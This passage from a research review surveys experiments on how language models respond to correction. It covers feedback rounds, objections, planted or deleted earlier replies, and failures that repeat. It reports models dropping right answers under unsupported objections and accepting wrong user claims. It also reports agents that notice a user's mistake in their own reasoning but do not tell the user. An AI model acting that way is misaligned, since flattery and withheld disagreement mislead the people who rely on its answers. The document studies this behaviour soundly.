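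Other studies find repetition but don't measure the effect of a failure record. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that models tend to choose whichever action is most frequent in their context, even when it earns little reward, and that training with rewards reduces this tendency without removing it. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that several open reasoning models repeat the same text endlessly when sampled with little randomness, and that smaller models in a family loop more. Measuring corrective gain on a larger open model would take fairly little compute, since it requires a few hundred passes through the model and no generated text. The most informative version would use the model's own mistakes, with reasoning switched on and off.

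## Correction experiments: when models resist good feedback and accept bad feedback

Researchers can also correct a model and count what it does next, which doesn't require access to its token probabilities. Models fail to use good feedback in some of these experiments and follow bad feedback in others, and the same model can do both.

### Ten rounds of accurate feedback

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to give models nearly ideal feedback. One model, the solver, answered a question. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake and the solver tried again, for up to ten rounds. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer, the solver's earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. It was instructed to help without revealing the answer, and software masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver's context contained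 all its earlier answers and the feedback on them.

The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. For each solver, the researchers calculated a target accuracy, the score it would reach if it used all the feedback it received. The target is below 100% when some of the feedback is faulty.

Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, after which the solvers levelled off below their targets. Even the best models ended 15–25% below target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% below on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so its gap amounts to a handful of questions. Both versions of Claude did become almost perfect at five-digit multiplication.

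Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify why errors persisted, based on the full record of each question that Claude never solved. It labeled 63% to 100% of these errors as resistance to feedback, depending on the task and the version of Claude, and most of the rest as the result of poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time on a sample.

"Resistance" here means the solver failed to incorporate clear and accurate feedback. The categories don't separate solvers that could have used the explanation from those that lacked the skill. In one task, solvers had to multiply ordinary numbers using the rules of base 16, and none got more than 20% right after ten rounds. They may have been unable to do it, in which case their errors wouldn't meet the ability condition for perseveration. The 63–100% range is therefore better read as an upper limit on the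 share of lasting errors that were perseveration.

Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence. MMLU, a broad exam, has four options per question, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would find the right one by its fourth attempt, even if it understood none of the feedback. Jiang and colleagues found that models often stayed with one or two options over several rounds. These repeats meet all three conditions for perseveration, because the context included the feedback that those options were wrong, and choosing another letter requires no special knowledge.

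Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the resistance without finding one that worked:

- *Confidence*: the average probability of the tokens in a solver's first answer did not predict its final accuracy on multiplication.
- *Familiarity*: solvers were not consistently better or worse at correcting answers about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages.
- *Complexity*: the number of reasoning steps a problem needed had little relation to resistance.
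- *Difficult questions*: different models got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of bad or unusually hard questions cannot be the main cause.

They also tried to force variety by making the output more random in each round, but this helped little. Generating 25 answers and discarding any the solver had already tried helped more, though accuracy still fell short of the target. Repeating the exact same answers seems to explain part of the gap, and new wrong answers seem to explain the rest.

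### Questioning an answer and supplying a new one

A user's correction often combines an objection with a replacement answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the two. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. Tran then continued each conversation with different replies.

| User's reply | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
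| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects, with no other answer | 12 (15%) | 71 (60%) |
| States the right answer | 57 (70%) | 10 (8%) |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 (80%) | 15 (13%) |
| States a wrong answer | 1 (1%) | 77 (65%) |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 (25%) |

When the user only objected, the model abandoned about six right answers for every wrong one it corrected. When the user only stated an answer, the model accepted it almost as often if it was wrong (65%) as if it was right (70%). Oddly, when the user also objected, the model accepted more of the right answers and far fewer of the wrong ones.

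Tran also followed the 81 wrong answers over more turns. Asking again had fixed one by the third turn, two by the fifth and three by the tenth. Starting a fresh chat fixed none. Stating the right answer at the third turn fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording, and even tentative wording fixed 79%. In repeat experiments with larger samples and other small open models, replies that didn't state the right answer always fixed fewer than 15% of persistent errors by the main scoring method.

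The failure of re-asking is weak evidence of perseveration because the user never said the answer was wrong, and the message included the instruction "Do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong." The shorter message "Again, briefly." corrected only four answers. The fresh-chat result is also unsurprising, since a model that always picks its most probable next token should make the same mistake again.

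In many of these cases the model probably lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. When Tran allowed it to abstain, it did so on 94% of the persistent errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had been getting right.

A model can also correct its answer by copying one the user supplies. Most of the repaired answers repeated the user's text exactly, so they are not evidence that the model had worked out why its first answer was wrong.

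Counting how many answers a model repairs doesn't show whether it kept its remaining wrong answers or replaced them with new wrong ones. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) separated these cases in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* They gave five models about 5,100 short maths problems, roughly half of them unsolvable, then asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model's specific answer was correct, or suggested 36, which was never the right answer.

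On solvable problems they had first got wrong, GPT-4o kept its old answer 72–73% of the time and Phi-4, a Microsoft model, 75–82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its old answer in 57–59% of cases, corrected it in 12–24% and gave a new wrong answer in 20–29%. Claude's figures come from only about 50 errors, because it solved 98% of the solvable problems at the first attempt.

Mistral 7B, by contrast, replaced 79% of its wrong answers with new wrong ones when the user suggested 36. These new errors lower accuracy as much as GPT-4o's unchanged errors do, but only the unchanged errors resemble perseveration. GPT-4o was no more likely to answer 36 when the user suggested it.

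The fifth model, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, corrected 62–70% of its errors on solvable problems but kept only 57–69% of its right answers. The size of this loss is uncertain because the appendix reports 37% accuracy after the follow-ups, which is lower than those rates allow.

Two of the three follow-ups only expressed doubt, and the third suggested a wrong answer, so none was a good correction. GPT-4o had solved 97% of the solvable problems, so being asked whether it was sure would be little reason to change its answer.

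### Saying "wrong", explaining why and supplying the answer

These experiments suggest a distinction between three kinds of feedback. Telling the model it is wrong ("that failed" in the calendar example) rules out one answer. Explaining why ("the date format is wrong") also gives the model some guidance on how to find a better one. Supplying the answer ("write the date as 2026-09-19") means the model only has to decide whether to accept it.

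None of the studies compares all three on the same questions, but two compare neighbouring kinds or the two extremes. In the table, the percentages from Jiang and colleagues are final accuracy after ten rounds, including questions the solver got right on the first try, while Tran's are the share of wrong answers repaired.

| Experiment | "Wrong" only | With explanation | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
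| Jiang and colleagues: Llama 4 Maverick on AIME | 47% | 73% | – |
| Jiang and colleagues: Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA | 86% | 97% | – |
| Tran: Qwen2.5-7B on trivia | 15% | – | 70–80% |

Tran also tested real evidence by adding a note to the user's message, a sentence that a search program had chosen from documents about the question. Across four models, the models corrected 67–76% of persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer and 2–12% when it did not. Sentences without the answer also made the models lose 22–70% of answers that had been right. This does not show that explanations are useless, because a loosely related sentence does not explain a mistake.

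The order does not hold everywhere. The DeepSeek-trained model corrected most of its arithmetic errors without being given explanations or the right answers. Tran found that when models had to give short answers to school mathematics problems, telling them the right number fixed only 44% of persistent errors, compared with 10% for "Try again".

Whether a correction works probably depends more on what the model lacks than on the form of the feedback. If the model slipped in a calculation it can redo, expressing doubt may be enough. If it lacks a fact, the feedback has to supply that fact. If it cannot carry out a method, an explanation may not help, and supplying the answer solves only that one problem.

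Phi-4's response to correction can still depend heavily on the form of the feedback. It kept most of its wrong answers when Lachenmaier and colleagues merely questioned them. In Tran's trivia test, it switched to the right answer on 50 of about 60 questions when the user objected and supplied that answer. When the user objected and supplied a wrong answer instead, it gave up only 8 of about 140 right answers.

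### Agents that follow bad advice

Most of the models above were less selective than Phi-4, and agents often follow bad suggestions too. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the "XY problem", in which a person asks for help with an attempted solution, X, instead of the real problem, Y. The study took tasks from six benchmarks and added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each. In most of the benchmarks, a model that had seen the correct solution wrote the suggestions. They were phrased as opinions, such as "I think the issue is in...", so the original task and its solution stayed the same.

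The main measure is the relative change in score:

change = (score with the suggestion − original score) / original score

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, a relative drop of about 47%. Across the six benchmarks, scores fell by 6–16% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16–24% for GPT-5.5. The score rose in only one of the 30 comparisons, by 2.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash on a programming benchmark.

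In failed runs, the agent had often accepted the wrong suggestion early on. Wu and colleagues had a model classify these cases, and the most common type was accepting the suggestion as fact without examining it. But even when the system instructions told them always to follow the wrong suggestion, agents solved 50–61% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by running tests and correcting themselves.

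In simulated customer service, agents identified the problem with the user's request in their written reasoning in 92% of conversations on average. But in 23–34% of those conversations, depending on the Gemini model, the agent did not tell the user it disagreed. An agent that yields to a user may therefore have noticed the mistake. When simulated users insisted on their suggestion until the agent explained the problem, the drop in score was larger in seven of nine comparisons, though usually by only a few percentage points.

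*XYEval* introduces the bad advice with the task, so it does not show agents giving up a good plan they had already started. It does suggest how sycophancy could lead to perseveration. Agents sometimes described the user's suggestion as their own hypothesis, so they might continue with it even if the user later withdrew it, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

### Sycophancy and stubbornness on the same questions

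*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoPE-Bench, which tests models on the same questions for both sycophancy (abandoning an answer without good reason) and perseveration (keeping one despite good reason to change). An answer counts as sycophantic if it matches a user's unsupported wrong claim. The paper calls it contextual stubbornness when a model keeps its original answer even though the text supplied with the question supports another.

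Each question has six versions:

1. The question alone.
2. A user's claim that supports the right answer.
3. A user's claim that supports a wrong answer.
4. A text that supports the right answer.
5. A text that supports a different answer.
6. A wrong claim together with a text that supports a third answer.

In one example of the sixth version, the question is when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame was built in Cleveland. The model answers 1995 when given only the question, the researchers have edited the passage to support 1987, and the user says a professor claimed it was 2010. The model's reply shows whether it followed its original answer, the passage or the user.

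On questions of this kind, Qwen3.5-9B followed the text 44.0% of the time, kept its original answer 25.8% of the time and followed the user 22.5% of the time. Its other replies did not clearly match any of the three. It was therefore stubborn about as often as it was sycophantic under the same conditions.

He and colleagues also ran a two-turn version, in which the model answers first and then receives the text and the claim. They repeated it with a system prompt that described Andrew, an independent thinker who relies on evidence and not social pressure, and told the model to answer as Andrew would. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without this prompt, then with it.

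| Model | Followed the text | Kept its first answer | Followed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 42.5 → 40.3 | 17.2 → 33.6 | 36.6 → 21.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.1 → 30.1 | 18.5 → 38.7 | 46.2 → 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.9 → 30.9 | 24.8 → 32.9 | 37.6 → 31.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 38.5 → 37.0 | 30.2 → 55.7 | 25.0 → 3.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31.2 → 24.2 | 40.9 → 68.3 | 22.6 → 3.8 |

The prompt reduced sycophancy in every model, but the models mostly returned to their first answer instead of switching to the one in the text. Measuring sycophancy alone would have made this look like a clear improvement. He and colleagues also tried steering the models' attention away from the claim and toward the text.

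Reducing a model's resistance to good feedback does not always make it accept more bad feedback, or vice versa. When Qwen3.8-27B received only the conflicting text in the second turn, it followed the text 85.5% of the time, so it kept its first answer in at most 14.5% of cases. When the user's wrong claim was added, the model kept its first answer in 40.9% of cases, although the claim did not support that answer either. The disagreement between the two new sources seems to have made the model return to its first answer.

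Some of the measured resistance to correction is justified, because the conflicting texts are false by design. For example, the Hall of Fame building did open in 1995. Half of the questions come with a passage and, in the single-message version, an instruction to use it. The other half come with only a short note asserting a false answer. A model may be right to reject such a note, and under the sufficiency condition, keeping a well-supported answer against it is not perseveration. Qwen3.5-9B followed the text on 67% of the passage questions and 43% of the note questions.

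### How one model can show both failures

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured two opposing effects in one model, Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, and then made a final choice. It could see its first answer in half of the conditions, while in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

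Seeing its own answer made the model much less likely to change it. Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar effect in people. Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

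The model also overreacted to disagreement. When the advice opposed its first answer, it switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. To judge whether this was too much, the researchers compared its confidence with Bayes' rule. If the model's confidence in its first answer is c and the adviser's accuracy is r, its confidence after opposing advice should be:

c × (1 − r) / [c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × r]

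Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The formula gives 63%, so the model's confidence should fall by 17 percentage points and it should keep its answer. When the model's answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. When the answer was visible, the ratio was 2.0, after removing the boost from visibility. The next table applies these averages to the example.

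| Case | Calculation | Final confidence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.80 − 0.17 | 0.63 | Keep |
| First answer hidden | 0.80 − 2.6 × 0.17 | 0.36 | Switch |
| First answer visible | 0.80 − 2.0 × 0.17 + 0.21 | 0.67 | Keep |

The real ratios varied between questions, but the example shows how the effects combine. The same advice can be too persuasive or slightly too weak, depending on whether the model can see its own answer. Supporting advice produced 1.1 times the ideal change.

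An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is only guessing, so its advice should have no effect. Yet the model usually switched to such an adviser's choice when its first answer was hidden and its own confidence was below 0.77.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured their visible answers, and GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice. The researchers could not measure overreaction in o1-preview because they had no access to its token probabilities.

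The visible answer might have mattered only because the model copied it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own visible answers, so it must have used the question as well as the earlier answer. The task was easy and the model's first answers were always right, so copying could still play a part when the model is unsure.

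Kumaran and colleagues also found that the model was less likely to change answers it was confident about, whereas Jiang and colleagues found no link between confidence and success after feedback. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of a single answer letter and looked at whether the model changed its answer. Jiang and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a worked solution and looked at whether the model reached the right answer.

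The number of possible answers may explain why a model that changes its answer so easily here can seem to resist correction elsewhere. With two options, advice against one also identifies the other, but on an open question, telling the model that its answer is wrong doesn't identify a replacement. Suppose a model gives its old answer a probability of 60% and spreads the other 40% evenly over 40 alternatives. If criticism halves the old answer's probability to 30%, each alternative rises to only 1.75%, so the old answer is still the most likely. If the user names one alternative and it gains all 30 percentage points that the old answer loses, it reaches 31% and becomes the most likely answer, whether or not it is right. This explanation would fit Tran's results, but none of these studies tests it directly.

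## Edited conversations: whether a model's own words hold it back

Showing Gemma 3 12B its own first answer made it less likely to change that answer, and a longer conversation contains many such answers. To measure their effect, researchers keep the user's messages unchanged, delete or rewrite the model's earlier replies, and have the model write its final answer again. The user's messages are identical in both versions, so any difference in the final answer comes from the edited replies or from chance variation between runs.

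### A task revealed in pieces

Most of these experiments build on a test from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split 600 complete instructions into short pieces, which a simulated user revealed one per turn. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight and gives the numbers later. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that has already answered three hours has to change its answer to five.

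In the 2026 conference version, Laban and colleagues report results for 15 models on six kinds of task. Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction was split into pieces and given turn by turn than when the model got the original all at once. Giving all the pieces in a single list lowered scores by only about 5%, so rewording the instruction explains little of the drop. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a later test by Laban's team, where the drop for newer models was 33%.

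The models could still solve most of the tasks some of the time. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and found that the 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. They describe this as a loss of reliability more than of ability. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this distinction comes partly from how the two are measured. If a model succeeds in six of ten runs instead of all ten, its best runs still score 100, so the whole decline counts as lost reliability.

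In one version of the test, after revealing all the pieces, the user told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, restated everything in one list and asked it to try again. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| Model | Original instruction | Pieces in one list | Turn by turn | Turn by turn, then correction and full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
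| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

The final message contained everything in the single list, yet the models scored 14 to 18 points lower than when they received only the list. The earlier conversation must have caused most of this difference. The scores don't show whether the models repeated their old answers or made new mistakes. The earlier conversation also included the user's scattered messages as well as the models' replies.

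The models' early answers are the main suspected cause of their poor performance. On programming and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This correlation doesn't establish that answering early lowers scores, because a model may be more likely to wait on problems that it handles well for other reasons.

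### Removing all the earlier replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated the models' replies from the user's messages. They replayed 2,973 conversations of this kind from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged." If U stands for a user message and A for a reply, the effect of the edit on a conversation with T turns is:

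effect = score(U1, "Acknowledged.", U2, "Acknowledged.", …, UT) − score(U1, A1, U2, A2, …, UT)

Removing the five models' replies raised their scores by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Receiving the instructions in pieces had lowered their scores by 0.186 on average, so the removal recovered about a seventh of the loss.

This small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that involved calling software functions. They fell by 0.13 on programming tasks, perhaps because the deleted replies contained a draft the model could have built on. Four of the models improved overall, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.15. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the edit turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures.

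Some answers would have changed even without the edits, because models do not always give the same answer twice. To account for this, Li and colleagues took 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B and compared the final answers from the edited versions with new final answers generated from the original replies. The answers from the edited versions scored 0.36 higher. The 40 conversations were chosen from ones that had gone badly, so the result confirms that earlier replies can do harm but doesn't show how often they do.

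Shorter text does not seem to explain the effect either. On 264 conversations, repeating "Acknowledged." to match the word count of each original reply improved scores by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for using it once.

In ordinary conversations, the value of a model's earlier replies depends on what the user asks next. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds and had GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models respond to each user message after the first. Each model responded with the full conversation and with several reduced versions of it, and GPT-5 judged which response was better. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with the reduced version as with the full conversation, or better.

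| What the model saw before the current message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The last user message and reply only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

About 36% of the later user messages were new requests that made sense by themselves, and leaving out the earlier replies did little harm for these. It did more harm when the user referred to something in a reply, as when one user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." On follow-up messages, GPT-5.2's response without the earlier replies won only about 30% of the comparisons.

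In this experiment, the earlier replies came from the original conversations, so other models had written them. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model saw its own replies, and two of the three open models did better when those replies were left out.

A summary can help by removing old material that the model would otherwise reuse. One user asked for a function to divide a table of texts into segments, and later asked for a different function that took a single text. The model mostly reused the old function when it had the full conversation in its context, but wrote the new one when it had one-sentence summaries instead.

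Huang and colleagues describe a similar pattern, "intent override", in which the model follows an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, found this in 39 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses (about 5%). It also found old code and false claims carried over from earlier replies. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge no longer found any of these problems in the 96 cases they tested.

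That result is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing the old replies also removed any old code or false claims that could carry over, so the problems almost had to disappear. A rerun with the original replies would have shown how many of the problems disappear by chance.

### Editing one reply at a time

Since some replies help and others do harm, Li and colleagues also tested them individually. They chose 237 conversations that had scored worse than the same task given in one message. In each test, they replaced one reply with "Acknowledged.", left everything before it unchanged, and had the model regenerate all later replies to the recorded user messages.

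In 64% of the conversations, at least one of these edits improved the score. This percentage would be well above zero even if the edits did nothing, because every conversation had originally gone badly and got about six new attempts. If a failed conversation had a 10% chance of succeeding on each rerun, six reruns would produce at least one success 47% of the time.

Li and colleagues' comparison with unedited reruns is therefore more informative. Of 219 edits to conversations with Qwen3-14B, 57 gave a better score than a rerun that kept the original reply, 35 gave a worse one and 127 made no difference. The average gain was 0.085, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.154. Individual replies can hold a model back, but most had no measurable effect.

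The effect of editing a reply had almost no correlation (−0.005) with the number of user messages between that reply and the final request. The harmful replies were not concentrated near the end, so a rule such as deleting the latest reply would miss many of them. The replays also don't capture a reply's effect on the user, who might have written something different after seeing "Acknowledged."

### Planting right and wrong answers

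Planting a reply makes the cause of any change clearer than deleting one does, because researchers choose the planted reply's content. Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) did both in *The Cost of Conversation*, using conversations about videos. The user asks, for example, "Which object in this video am I thinking of?" and gives true clues one at a time, such as that the object collides with something blue. Together the clues identify one answer, and the video stays in the context throughout.

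Across 18 models, accuracy was 97% as high with the clues in a single list as with an ordinary paragraph, but 75% as high with the clues given turn by turn. Suresh and colleagues then edited six models' earlier replies on 3,218 questions. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right.

| Model | Original replies | Replies deleted | Replies replaced by "Noted." | Wrong answer planted | Right answer planted |
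|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 92.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 | 90.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 | 59.1 |

Deleting the replies helped every model. For the four models with comparable single-message scores, it recovered between 27% (LLaVA-Video-7B) and 83% (Qwen3-VL-8B) of what they lost by getting the clues turn by turn. Li and colleagues' edit recovered much less on average, possibly because replies in the video task are mostly guesses, so deleting them loses little, while a reply in a programming task may contain useful work.

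The planted answers are the most direct evidence that earlier replies can determine later ones. The five open models became far less accurate after a wrong answer was planted, even though the clues ruled it out. GPT-4.1 was much less affected. Its accuracy differed by 13 points between wrong and right planted answers, compared with 77 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. Five of the six models in this experiment are fairly small, so leading models may not show such large effects. In the turn-by-turn test without edits, o3 and Grok-4.3 also lost much less accuracy than most of the other models.

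Suresh and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies make it rely less on the video. They greyed out either the frames that showed the relevant event or the same number of other frames. With all the clues in one message, greying out the relevant frames lowered accuracy by 15.0 points more than greying out the other frames. With the clues spread over several turns, the difference was 5.7 points, and deleting the earlier replies raised it to 13.7 points.

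A model that is often wrong has less accuracy to lose, which could explain some of the change. But deleting the replies raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy only from 45% to 51%, while its average sensitivity to the relevant frames rose by 17.9 points. The models seem to have relied on their earlier text instead of the video. This isn't always a mistake, because an earlier reply may accurately describe what happened.

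### Tracing errors back to earlier replies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, looked for the source of errors without editing the conversations. They introduced the term contextual inertia for a model's tendency to keep to its earlier reasoning, right or wrong, and developed a training method to reduce it. In some of their simulated conversations the user adds information, and in others the user starts with wrong figures and corrects them one by one.

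Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify why conversations ended in a wrong answer. It attributed 70–90% of the errors to wrong or misleading earlier replies, and the rest to new mistakes in the final turn. The study included only problems that the tested model solved more than 70% of the time when it had all the information at once, so inability is unlikely to explain most of the errors.

Still, a judge that finds the same mistake in an early reply and the final answer cannot tell whether the first caused the second. A model that misunderstands a problem in the same way every time would repeat the mistake even if it never saw its earlier reply. Deleting the reply can separate these cases. When Li and colleagues did so, about half of the failures became successes, some of which would have happened by chance. The models and tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that 70–90% may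 overstate the share of errors that earlier replies cause.

GPT-4o also rated how closely each final answer followed the reasoning in the reply before it. Most followed it closely, and the ratings were similar whether the final answer was right or wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that inertia is equally strong after good and bad histories.

However, they counted a history as good if it led to a right final answer, even if earlier replies were wrong. A conversation in which the model abandoned a bad plan and succeeded would therefore count as good. Following earlier reasoning closely is also often correct, for example when the user's latest message changes only one number. The similar ratings fit their explanation, but an experiment that planted good and bad reasoning in otherwise identical conversations would test it better.

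### After a user withdraws a false claim

A model's earlier replies can also contain a mistake that came from the user. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters return to their normal answers after the user takes back a false claim. The test used 500 multiple-choice questions each from TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro. In one example, a user insists that toads are not frogs, the model gives in, and the user then asks it to ignore the earlier messages and answer from factual knowledge.

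The main measure compares the probability of the wrong answer, w, with its probability when the model sees only the question:

gap = P(w | pressure and withdrawal) − P(w | question alone)

On MMLU-Pro, which has difficult questions from many subjects, the gap after a request to ignore the pressure was 0.63 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-14B. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the larger model's gap was small. Shnaidman also tried other ways of undoing the pressure and counted in how many of the 14 combinations of seven models and two benchmarks the model's accuracy and answer probabilities returned almost to normal.

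| What happened after the pressure | Earlier conversation | Returned almost to normal |
|---|---|---|
| The user retracted the claim, a system message warned about it, or the model checked its own answer | Kept in full | 2–3 of 14 |
| The software summarised the conversation neutrally | Replaced by a summary | 11 of 14 |
| The software restated the facts of the task | Replaced by the restatement | 12 of 14 |
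| The software removed the pressure | Deleted | 14 of 14 |

The last result is almost guaranteed, because deleting the pressure leaves nearly the same context as the comparison context. The weak effect of a retraction is more informative. The user says "I was wrong earlier. My previous claim was incorrect", and the model would have answered many of the questions correctly without the pressure. If it still gives the user's wrong answer on one of those questions, its behavior meets all three conditions for perseveration.

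The earlier conversation includes both the user's claims and the model's agreement with them, so its effect may not come from the model's own words. Deleting only the model's replies would show how much each contributes.

Adding reliable evidence worked much better than a retraction, even with the whole conversation still in context. Average accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%, and the share of answers that followed the user's false claim fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. The evidence came from the benchmark itself, so this was close to giving the model the right answer. Still, the result shows that these models could answer correctly despite the earlier pressure when the new information was strong enough.

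### Copying words or keeping to a conclusion

The language models did better when researchers removed the old answer or strengthened the evidence for a new one, but telling them to disregard the old answer often failed. This pattern resembles clinical accounts in which a past response competes with a present cue, such as Munakata's model of the A-not-B error. The resemblance is only in behaviour, because an infant's memory of the new hiding place fades, whereas both the old reply and the correction stay in a language model's context.

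Competition could work in two ways in a language model. The model might copy the words of its earlier reply, as in Gumaan's measurements, where copying accounted for most of the rise in a failed call's probability. Or it might stick to the reply's conclusion, regardless of its wording. Most editing experiments cannot separate these explanations, because deleting a reply removes both its words and its conclusion, and planting an answer adds both.

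There is some evidence for each. Kimi-VL-A3B copied "Noted." as its final answer to 2,126 of the 3,218 video questions, although the word expresses no conclusion. But in Shnaidman's control tests, neither the mere mention of the false answer nor a tendency to repeat the same option letter explained the remaining bias. The user's insistence on the claim seems to have mattered too.

A better test would vary the words and the conclusion separately. In the snowball problem, researchers could insert different replies just before the user mentions the melting, then measure how often the model's final answer is three hours, however it is worded. The predictions below assume that only one explanation is true at a time.

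| Planted reply | If the model copies words | If the model keeps to a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "Jay needs 3 hours." | More answers of "3 hours" | More answers of three hours, in any wording |
| "Jay needs 180 minutes." | More answers of "180 minutes", but not of "3 hours" | More answers of three hours, in any wording |
| "It is too early to say that Jay needs 3 hours." | More answers of "3 hours" | No increase |

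The test would also need a version with no planted reply, to count how often the model makes the mistake without it. Another version could show the first sentence as a message from someone else, to test whether it matters that the words appear to be the model's own. If the words have the same effect whoever seems to have written them, the problem is a general sensitivity to text in the context rather than a special effect of the model's own replies.

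## Does the failure grow with conversation length?

A few earlier replies can be enough to make a model harder to redirect, and an agent's transcript may contain hundreds. Correction seems to get harder as errors build up. The evidence that length alone has this effect is weaker and less consistent.

"Longer" can mean at least five things, which usually increase together:

- *More tokens*: the context contains more text of any kind.
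- *More turns*: the conversation has more separate exchanges.
- *More repetitions*: the same failed action appears several times.
- *Greater distance*: more text separates the correction from the next action.
- *Compaction*: the transcript has outgrown the model's limit, so the harness has replaced older parts, perhaps including the correction, with a summary.

Even a model that never gets worse will make more mistakes in a longer task, because it has more chances to make them. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. Sinha and colleagues point out that this falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps for p = 0.99. To show that correction gets harder as a conversation gets longer, researchers therefore have to measure the failure rate per step or per correction,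 not just the share of long sessions that contain a failure.

### Repeating the same failure

Gumaan tested repetition directly in two small models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first failure record raised the log-probability of the failed call by 18.9 nats. A second identical failure added 3.33 nats, making the call about 28 times as likely as it was after one failure, and a third added only 0.7 nats.

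The effect flattened more in SmolLM2-135M, where the increase in the log-probability of repeating the call rose from 3.06 to 3.29 nats, than in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where it rose from 3.61 to 4.78. This may be partly because a log-probability cannot exceed zero, and SmolLM2-135M would already have repeated the call exactly in 43% of cases after one failure.

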